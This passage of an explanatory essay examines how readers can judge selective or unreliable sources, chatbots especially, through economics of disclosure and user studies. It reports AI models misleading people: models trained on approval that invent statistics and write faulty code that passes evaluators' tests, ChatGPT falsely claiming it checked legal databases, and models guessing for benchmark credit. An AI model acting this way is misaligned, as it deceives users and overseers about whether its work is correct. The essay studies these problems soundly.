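The considerations on the arguer's list are still evidence, though. dkl9 (2023) argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that it is usually harder to make a convincing case for a false claim than for a true one. In the example with 20 considerations, an arguer who lists every favourable one will have at least 13 of them 66% of the time if the claim is true, and less than 1% of the time if it is false. A list that long would be strong evidence even from someone paid to write it, provided the reader can confirm each item and knows there are only 20 considerations in total.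 The total matters because an arguer with thousands to choose from could find 13 that favour almost any claim.

*Against the Bottom Line*, another reply, argues that what matters is the quality of the process that selected the conclusion. With a chatbot, the user may have selected it. Someone who asks "Why is coffee good for the heart?" has already chosen a conclusion, while someone who asks "How does coffee affect the heart?" has left it open.

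Yudkowsky meant the parable as a warning about one's own thinking, not as a way to dismiss conclusions one dislikes. If a clever arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. He adds in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* that people annoyed by an opposing argument usually know their own side's best points already, so they have no reason to assume the arguer is hiding others. They should worry about selection when they hear an argument for the first time and from only one side, as many people do when they ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject.

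### What silence reveals

Sometimes a reader can work out what the author left out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller doesn't have to state the number but can't lie about it. A seller with 100 apples will say so, because buyers will pay more. Buyers can then infer from silence that a box holds at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak up, and so on down to the empty box. Economists call this unravelling. Similarly, "at least six apples" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that is compatible with the seller's statement, so the seller might as well tell them everything.

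*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misreport them. If the buyer can detect that something is being withheld, the buyer's "extreme skepticism" forces the salesman to disclose everything relevant to the purchase. But if the buyer can take in only a few of the facts, the salesman can report the most favourable ones. The buyer then reasonably assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one, but still doesn't know how bad the unreported facts are.

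These results depend on strong assumptions. The source must tell the truth, and the reader must be able to verify easily what it discloses, know that it has the facts, and know which way it leans. Without knowing which way the source leans, the reader can't tell what kind of fact is likely to be missing. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need to hear from competing sources. If the decision-maker lacks that knowledge, competition is not generally enough either, although it can reduce or remove the need for the knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug may not know which trials exist, or whether the chatbot's training has made it more likely to recommend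 drugs.

Silence is also weaker evidence when the source may not know anything. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) gives the example of a company developing a product. Investors who are sure that the manager has news about it will treat his silence as bad news. But if he may have no news, he can keep quiet about bad news and be mistaken for a manager who has heard nothing.

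Suppose that news about a claim is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a source has the news with probability *q*. The source reports the news if it is good and otherwise says nothing. If the source says nothing, the probability that the news is good is (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*). This is zero if the source is certain to have the news, 9% if *q* = 0.9, 33% if *q* = 0.5 and 47% if *q* = 0.1. When a chatbot doesn't mention side effects, the reader can infer a lot if the chatbot has just read the full trial report, but very little if the chatbot may never have seen one.

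Hummel and colleagues also show that unravelling can fail when there is no worst possible case. A suspicious buyer of a box of apples can assume nothing worse than an empty box. But if there is no limit to how bad the truth could be, a listener has no worst case to assume, and some sources will gain by keeping quiet.

### An investigation designed to convict

A source can also steer a reader without hiding anything. The main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must report the full result honestly.

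A prosecutor chooses how to investigate 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits all of them. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and, with probability 3/7, each of the 70 innocent ones, which adds 30 innocent people on average. Each incriminated defendant is therefore exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 people on average, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

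Her reasoning is sound, since no other verdict would be more likely to be right given each result. But the investigation hasn't made her verdicts more accurate, even though its results are honest. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the prosecutor's investigation, she convicts 60 defendants and acquits 40. She is right about 30 of the convictions and all 40 acquittals, which is again 70 correct verdicts.

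If a stricter judge required guilt to be 90% likely, the same prosecutor could incriminate only about three innocent people, and the judge would convict about 33 people, 30 of them guilty. A reader who demands more certainty can therefore get better evidence from a biased source, as long as the source knows about the demand and wants to meet it.

This prosecutor knows how common guilt is, but *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers one who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. That figure alone is compatible with anything from 20% to 70% of defendants being guilty. The share is 20% if half of those convicted are innocent and all the acquittals are correct, and 70% if all the convictions are correct and half of those acquitted are guilty.

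An economist's forum post, also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, relates the model to persuasive AI. One participant expected that listing the possible states of the world, as the model requires, would usually be impossible in practice. Another difficulty is that a chatbot's reader usually knows less than the judge. The reader may see an accurate report of one search without knowing why the system ran it or whether it ran others.

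### Refusing to be persuaded

A reader who keeps being misled might stop listening to arguments on some subjects. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues that this is often the right thing to do. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive and contradicted one another. For instance, Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

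He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what the professors say. If someone now offers him a brilliant argument about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind. He reasons that if false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true. In the earlier notation for fallible checkers, his *a* equals his *f*. Selected evidence helps explain how this could happen to an intelligent reader, since careful reading won't reveal what the author left out.

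Alexander concedes that this policy also blocks correct arguments. He thinks people who never develop such helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. He is glad some of them exist.

The objection seems stronger against everyone adopting the policy than against one reader doing so. A reader who can't tell good arguments from bad in some field would gain nothing by judging them instead of ignoring them all. But if everyone ignored them, the professors' mistakes would never be corrected. The policy also relies on the reader having sensible beliefs to fall back on. Alexander notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work, and people there who reject every weird-sounding argument will go on believing in it.

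Readers may also claim they can't judge an argument whenever they dislike its conclusion. Alexander usually trusts his own reasoning, except with notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. A reader can test whether a field's arguments are too deceptive to judge by having a chatbot argue both sides of ten questions with known answers, picking the more convincing side each time, and then looking up the answers. If the false side wins about half the time, the reader should stop relying on how convincing arguments in that field seem.

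### Finding what the author left out

The simplest remedy is to ask for the best opposing case. Courts do this on the theory, as Yudkowsky explains it, that it is easier to find two biased people than one unbiased one, and that between them somebody will have a motive to present each piece of evidence. Structured debate between AI systems relies on the same idea. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers would be almost as good as a curious inquirer for a choice between two boxes, but less good for questions with many possible answers. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that adding sources can leave the reader worse off when verifiable information is costly to disclose, because each source may reveal less if others are also providing it.

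A weak opposing case can also mislead. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, a page on Gwern.net, points out that people who expect to hear the best evidence for a view, but hear something weaker, can reasonably become less inclined to accept it. In the running example, a chatbot that had given eight considerations for the claim might offer only three of the 12 against it. A reader who assumed there were only three would put the odds at 32 to 1 in favour. It may help to ask for the opposing case in a new conversation, without revealing the first answer, and to ask that it be as full as the original case.

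Searching independently is slower, but even a small search can reveal omissions. If the reader finds three of the 20 considerations at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be missing from the chatbot's list of eight. The chance is lower if the reader's search engine tends to find the same well-known items as the chatbot.

The most thorough option is to fix the question and the search method before seeing any results. For the drug, the reader could decide to search two named databases for every randomised trial with at least 500 patients, and to count every one whatever it found. This is like naming the fourth, sixth and ninth flips before anyone tosses the coin, when three heads really would be worth 8 to 1. It also stops the source from choosing the test, as the prosecutor did. The rules have to stay the same after the results are seen, since dropping two inconvenient trials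 as "too old" would be another way of starting from the conclusion. A chatbot doing the search may still miss a trial or leave one out, but anyone with the same instructions can repeat the search and compare the lists.

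## Fluent sources that do not track the truth

The sources in the previous examples left facts out but didn't invent any. A chatbot can also describe a drug trial that never took place, in the same confident prose it would use for a real one. This can happen even if the chatbot isn't biased towards a particular conclusion, because its output may not depend on the facts.

Suppose people ask a system about 1,000 pairs of drugs, 50 of which are dangerous to take together. If the system always answers "safe", it is right 95% of the time. But it gives the same answer for the dangerous pairs, so anyone who already knows that 95% of the pairs are safe learns nothing from it.

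Philosophers would say that this system doesn't track the truth. Robert Nozick introduced the idea in 1981 as part of a theory of knowledge. On his theory, someone who knows a fact would believe it if it were true and would not if it were false. Similarly, a source tracks the truth when its claims would be different if the facts were different.

A system that looks up each pair and gets 90% right, whether the pair is safe or dangerous, has lower overall accuracy than one that always answers "safe", but its answers are more useful. It calls 860 pairs safe, and 855 of them are, so a reader who gets that answer can be over 99% confident. Only 45 of its 140 warnings are correct, but a reader who gets a warning can ask a pharmacist. Its accuracy also stays the same when the mix of safe and dangerous pairs changes. If a pharmacist asks only about pairs she has doubts about, and half of them are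 dangerous, this system still gets 90% right, while the one that always answers "safe" drops to 50%.

A reader can test whether a system tracks the truth by asking it questions with known answers, as long as those answers are not all the same. Someone who asked only about safe pairs would get only correct answers, even from the useless system.

### Error, lying and bullshit

A nurse who misreads a chart and reports the wrong dose is mistaken, but she was trying to get it right. A liar says something he believes is false to make the listener believe it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for what people say without caring whether it is true. A student who hasn't done the reading and writes whatever sounds knowledgeable is bullshitting. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that bullshit need not be false, and that the bullshitter may not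 even intend to deceive us about the facts. He does misrepresent "his enterprise", because he seems to be trying to inform people when he isn't.

A liar has to pay attention to the truth to avoid it. Someone who knew that a car dealer always lied about accidents could learn whether a car had been in one by believing the opposite of what he said. This would not work with the student, whose sentences would be the same whatever the book contained.

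In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense. Developers build a language model to continue text in a way that resembles human writing, so they argue that it is designed to be convincing rather than accurate. If the model has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and if it has them, its design suggests that it intends to pass for a normal speaker. Either way, they argue, it is indifferent to the truth, so its output is bullshit even when correct. They call this "soft" bullshit, and tentatively suggest that it may also be "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. They dislike the usual word "hallucination" because it implies that the system normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

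The philosopher Magnus reaches the same conclusion in *On trusting chatbots*. He argues that a chatbot has only a model of discourse, so even an instruction to answer truthfully is more text for it to continue. If developers trained a language model on everything people have written about chess, it might play a decent game, but it would sometimes make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of a move.

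Some critics think "bullshit" is the wrong word. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on Springer Nature Communities, a site for researchers, argues that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. The KMWorld column *On Chat AI and BS* accepts that chatbots have a problem with the truth but denies that it is exactly the problem bullshitters have.

The first objection is that a source can be indifferent to the truth and still track it. A thermometer has no concern for accuracy, but it tracks the temperature because of how its maker built it. People check their claims mostly because they care about the truth, so a person's indifference is a good reason to expect that their claims won't follow the facts. A machine's designers may have found some other way to tie its output to the facts. Hicks and his co-authors may be right that chatbots are indifferent, but readers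 also need to know whether the output tracks the truth, which is an empirical question.

### What newer evidence does to the argument

Magnus considers an experiment that seems to contradict him. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on written records of Othello games. The model became good at suggesting legal moves, and they found compelling evidence that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot has also learned from debates about the game's history and essays on Shakespeare's play. He argues that any model of the board would be part of the chatbot's model of discourse, and that the wrong context could always overwhelm it.

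That is probably true, but if a chatbot's suggested move usually depends on where the pieces are, then it usually tracks the state of the board. People can measure how often the context overwhelms that dependence, and the rate may differ between Othello, tax law and medicine.

There is also some evidence, cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answer is correct. This signal is useful to a reader only if it affects the text. Otherwise, the model would be a little like a student who can tell which of his answers are guesses but writes them all in the same tone.

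Training can make a model's answers depend directly on the facts. If developers reward a model only when its answer to a sum is right, they select for whatever gets sums right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this on a small scale in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The models they rewarded for being correct became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often than models rewarded for seeming correct. Hicks and colleagues themselves compare training to artificial selection, and suggest that it could give a system something like an intention to pass for a person. By the same reasoning, selecting for correct answers could give a system something like an aim of being correct, at least on questions that developers can mark.

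Reasoning step by step also helps with some questions. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered one.

A chatbot that searches the web can change its answer when it finds a different page. But it may also answer when the search finds nothing, or claim to have run a search when it didn't. In 2023, two lawyers submitted a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and according to Magnus it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces such inventions, but point out that the usual way of scoring models still rewards guessing whenever the search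 fails.

The achievements of 2026 are evidence against the idea that these systems only imitate discourse. OpenAI's unreleased model proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so it can't have copied the proofs from its training text. Its results tracked the truth partly because Lean rejected the failed attempts. When Anthropic's scanning service reported a fault in curl's code, there usually was one, although presumably most of the code has none. But the service was usually wrong when it called the fault a vulnerability. The same report could therefore track the truth about whether there was a bug but hardly track it about whether the bug mattered.

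"Bullshit" now seems too broad a term for everything a chatbot outputs, though it still describes an invented court case quite well. Readers can struggle to tell an invented case from a real one because both can look equally professional.

### Style as a sign of competence

People often judge a writer they know nothing about by how the text is written. If an article on particle physics uses the terms as physicists do, that is some reason to believe it. Magnus explains this with Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field, and contributory expertise, which is closer to the ability to do the work. Some people have only the fluency, but most learn at least some of a subject's content while learning to talk about it, so fluency is a fairly good sign of knowledge.

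Suppose that half the people who write about a medical question understand it, and that 90% of those who do sound like experts, as do 10% of the others. A reader who finds an expert-sounding article can be 90% confident that its author understands the question. Now suppose that half of a chatbot's answers on the question are right, and that 98% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones sound expert. The chatbot sounds expert more often than the human writers do, but its style is no evidence that an answer is right. An expert-sounding answer is still only 50% likely to be right.

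The link breaks because developers trained the chatbot on expert prose, which teaches it the style of experts whether or not it also learns the facts. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, call the result "expert mimicry". It includes citations, well-structured answers and assertive phrasing, and they warn that users may mistake this polish for reliability. Magnus adds that a chatbot's signs of timidity or confidence needn't match the quality of its claims, whereas a human author usually distinguishes a report from a guess. (He also thinks that four other familiar ways of judging a source fail or work only partly with chatbots.)

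Polished writing may persuade readers even when they don't consciously treat the polish as evidence. Psychologists have found that people judge statements truer when they are easier to process, a quality called processing fluency. In an experiment that Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz published in 1999, people were more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the colour of the text made them easy to read. The effect was small, but the colour had no bearing on whether the statements were true. A chatbot's clear sentences and tidy headings could have a similar effect.

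Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, although the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A longer explanation gives readers more to check, which could help them tell right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't help readers who become more confident merely because there is more text.

### Marks for guessing

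Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, explain why models produce confident falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

A model first learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns in that text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Statisticians can use the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. Kalai and colleagues show that this share also sets a rough minimum for the model's errors. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the text, they expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the text is true.

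A model could still avoid the falsehoods by answering "I don't know". Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce such errors, but they measure progress with tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60 and all its claims are true. Guessing would raise its score to 70 on average, but about 30 of its claims would be false. The model that guesses ranks higher but is worse for anyone who relies on its answers. Its guesses also tend to be specific, because the tests can give a point for "30 September" but not for "sometime in autumn".

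Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave some. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains on average by answering if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which is true exactly when *p* > *t*. This is the same rule that tells a reader when a claim is likely enough to act on. With *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, so the guessing model scores 40 and the honest one still scores 60.

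The proposal would reward a model for showing its uncertainty, but it couldn't supply the missing birthdays. It also works only if the people who run the main leaderboards adopt it. Kalai and colleagues argue that another specialised test for hallucinations would make little difference while most other tests reward guessing.

### Training on people's approval

Developers can't mark every answer automatically, so they also use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, this process can reward whatever makes a wrong answer look right.

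Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers tried two kinds of reward for this task, one based on the public preferences of people comparing chatbots on a website and the other on judgements of arguments about such passages. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it. The researchers imitated these evaluators' habits by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

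After the training, people approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The false-acceptance rates below cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False-acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
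| Reading, task-specific judgements | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

In the second row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The training also lowered error verifiability, the degree to which an answer's justification helps a reader tell whether the answer is right. A higher false-acceptance rate makes each accepted answer less trustworthy.

The evaluators were still making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. But the arguments had become harder to fault. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited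 them as a reason for agreeing. Faulty programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these passed only 27% of the task's official tests, while the program from before training, which was also wrong but much clearer, had passed 58%.

These were small models, with about seven billion parameters each, and the evaluators had little time. The exact figures don't carry over to the systems of 2026, which developers have trained differently. But whatever the model's size, the incentive exists wherever developers reward answers for looking right to people who can't reliably tell. Rewarding correctness directly worked much better in the same study, but developers can only do that when they can mark the answer. It's easier to mark whether a program passes its tests than whether a pension policy is fair.

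Inspecting the model's internals didn't solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues adapted a method that had detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance at detecting their models' mistakes. The internal signals mentioned earlier may therefore exist for some kinds of error and not for others.

### Persuasive because there is so much of it

A much larger set of experiments shows how little persuasiveness can depend on accuracy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations in which a person or an AI system tried to persuade someone. In the first study, people rated a British policy proposal before and after chatting with a persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who had voted on the topics and were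 paid for about eight hours of preparation. They shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more.

The difference seems to come from volume. The AI systems' messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since trained against the AI.

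Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Thirteen averages can't establish causation, but the individual conversations showed a similar pattern. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the other person thought the persuader had "lied or made things up". People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

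In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and other colleagues found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A persuasive system can still be accurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but the people they talked to could hardly tell which claims were false.

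Hackenburg and colleagues do not settle why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener. People may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. That would be sensible with a human speaker, since someone who can produce 37 facts about rail fares has probably studied them. A chatbot can produce as many without looking anything up, so the number of facts is not a reliable sign of its competence, for the same reason that style isn't.

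Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But this fading does not help someone who has to decide today. The slowed-down system suggests that a reader could ask a chatbot for its two best claims, with sources, and look them up before asking for more. Two claims are much easier to check than 37, though the experiments did not test whether this approach improves people's judgement.

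## How well people judge AI reasoning

An explanation gives people more to check in an AI system's answer, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. To find out which effect is larger, researchers show some people answers alone and others similar answers with reasons or evidence, then count how often each group correctly judges whether an answer is right. In most of these experiments, reasons made people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Reasons helped people catch mistakes mainly when they made the answer easier to check.

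### Scoring a justification

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure error verifiability, or how much a justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Simply counting how often readers judge correctly after reading the justification can favour readers who accept every answer. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 answers are right. A reader who accepts them all catches no mistakes but is correct 90% of the time. A reader who catches 80 of the 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 of the right ones is correct 88% of the time.

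Zhu and colleagues therefore score wrong and right answers separately and give them equal weight. On that basis the first reader gets 50% and the second gets 84%. They also split each group by whether a rater who sees only the answer judges it correctly. Otherwise a justification could get credit for an answer that readers can easily check without it, such as 8,051 = 83 × 97. The balanced score is the average of the four results:

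*v* = ¼(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄).

Among wrong answers that looked right on their own, *v*₁ is the share that the rater rejects after reading the justification. The other three are the shares of correct verdicts on wrong answers that looked wrong, right answers that looked wrong, and right answers that looked right. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, the same as one who guesses.

In their human study, 19 university students judged answers to competition-style maths problems, and half of the answers were wrong. All the students had passed a screening test on judging similar answers. Each judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with one. They had about three minutes for each answer and no scratch paper or calculator. They were correct 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. The difference is about four judgements out of 152 and could easily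 be chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped.

Three small AI models judged the same answers. When they had to decide at once, they were correct 55% of the time from the answer alone and 85% with the justification. The first figure is low partly because the researchers chose the problems so that half of them misled an AI rater that saw only the answer. But the models also reached 85% without the justification when they could work on the problem first. The students probably also worked on the problems in their heads, which would explain why the justifications helped them so little.

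### More accurate models, less noticeable mistakes

The rest of the study is weaker evidence about people because it relies on AI raters, whose agreement with the students was only moderate. The raters judged seven models on five sets of questions, and the more accurate models tended to have lower balanced scores. On school arithmetic problems, for example, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time and had a balanced score of 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and scored 0.569, not far above guessing. The raters caught 60% of Llama's wrong answers that had looked right on their own, but only 7% of DeepSeek's.

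The pattern has exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which was right 90% of the time on the competition problems and also had the highest balanced score, 0.833. Much of the pattern also has a less worrying possible explanation. A model that gets 96% of its answers right probably fails on the hardest questions, where anyone would struggle to spot the mistake. The second split in the score only partly corrects for this.

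Comparing one model at different stages of training has the same problem. After Tulu 3.1 8B had learned to imitate good answers, the raters correctly rejected 71.7% of the arithmetic mistakes that looked right on their own. Its developers then trained it on preferences between pairs of answers, and the rejection rate fell to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong answers more fluent, which fits what Wen and colleagues found with human evaluators. But the model also became more accurate at that stage, so its remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot. The rejection rate rose again to 65.6% in the final version, and on the competition problems the balanced score rose slightly after preference training.

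The researchers also tried rewriting justifications without changing the answers. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler language all lowered the balanced score on the arithmetic problems and gave mixed results elsewhere. Making only the least confident answers sound uncertain helped very little, about as much as hedging every answer, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether their answers were right.

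Information from outside the original justification did help. For the maths problems, a model compared each justification with other attempts at the same question and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised the balanced score by 0.024 to 0.083. The same method didn't consistently help on factual questions, perhaps because a disagreement about a fact doesn't show which version is true. For those questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. But a reader who relies on these marks has to trust the fact-checking model.

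### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, tried to make sense of years of inconclusive experiments in which an AI system advised a person and explained its advice. They argued that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice, and that for most tasks no explanation makes verification easy. This would account for why explanations had rarely helped people and AI systems do better together than either did alone.

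An experiment from the same year illustrates their point. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge, and half the claims were false. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation.

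| What people saw | All claims judged correctly | When ChatGPT's explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Overall, the explanations seem as good as the passages, and people using the explanations took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who had no help. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, so people would have done slightly better by always copying them than by reading the explanations and deciding for themselves. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

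Another group saw ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. This reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) but did not make people more accurate than the passages did. Sometimes the flaw in the weaker argument was easy to see. ChatGPT argued against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that it has more than 13 moons by objecting that Neptune has 14. A reader who knows no astronomy can see that this supports the claim.

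These results come from small groups and an early version of ChatGPT, but a larger experiment with later systems found much the same effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual and mathematical questions together with answers from a fictional system called Theta. The answers varied in whether they were right, included an explanation, and linked to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which could have exposed a mistake.

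Sources worked better than explanations. They increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, even compared with wrong answers that had no explanation. This makes sense because a contradiction is one of the few faults a reader can find without knowing the subject, but the finding needs testing on more examples, since only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction.

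### Showing readers the evidence

If sources help because people can check the answer against them, showing the relevant passages directly should help too. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 members of the public, who judged 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third read an AI system's explanation of the answer.

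Overall accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 85.7%, with no statistically significant differences between the groups. But the group given the full article accepted 71.5% of answers, the group given the passages accepted 64.7%, and the group given the explanation accepted 86.5%. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group, we can estimate from these figures how many wrong answers each group accepted.

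| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Judged correctly | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | about 26% | about 89% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83.1% | about 19% | about 91% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | about 60% | about 79% |

People who read explanations accepted most of the wrong answers, but this hardly affected their overall accuracy because they also accepted nearly all the right ones. Those who read passages rejected about one in six right answers. If the source had been wrong half the time and people had judged in the same way, about 81% of the answers that passage readers accepted would have been right, compared with 62% for explanation readers. Whether people read passages or explanations therefore matters more when the source is unreliable, or when they don't know how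 reliable it is.

The explanations were unusually likely to mislead, because Irons and colleagues had told the explaining model to justify whatever answer it received, which was often wrong. Participants believed that a second AI system was checking the answer and would tell them whether it was correct. Some explanations pointed out that an answer was wrong, and the researchers left those in.

The differences came mostly from answers that combined information from several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, people were about equally accurate with any kind of support. For the combined answers, people who had the full article did significantly better than those who read an explanation. They also did better than those who had passages, though that difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may leave out something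 the reader needs.

A second experiment that year found no such harm from explanations. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims each, with an AI system's verdict and two documents they could open on the same screen. Some participants also got an explanation of the verdict, and others got an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to research the claim further. When the verdict was wrong, they used it 39.5% of the time if they had an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% if they had an explanation of the system's certainty and 35.5% if they had neither. These differences were not statistically significant.

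The documents may have prevented the explanations from doing harm. Participants said they relied on the documents for 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. A document on the same screen takes less effort to consult than a link, and Warren and colleagues report that people in the experiment with Theta clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time.

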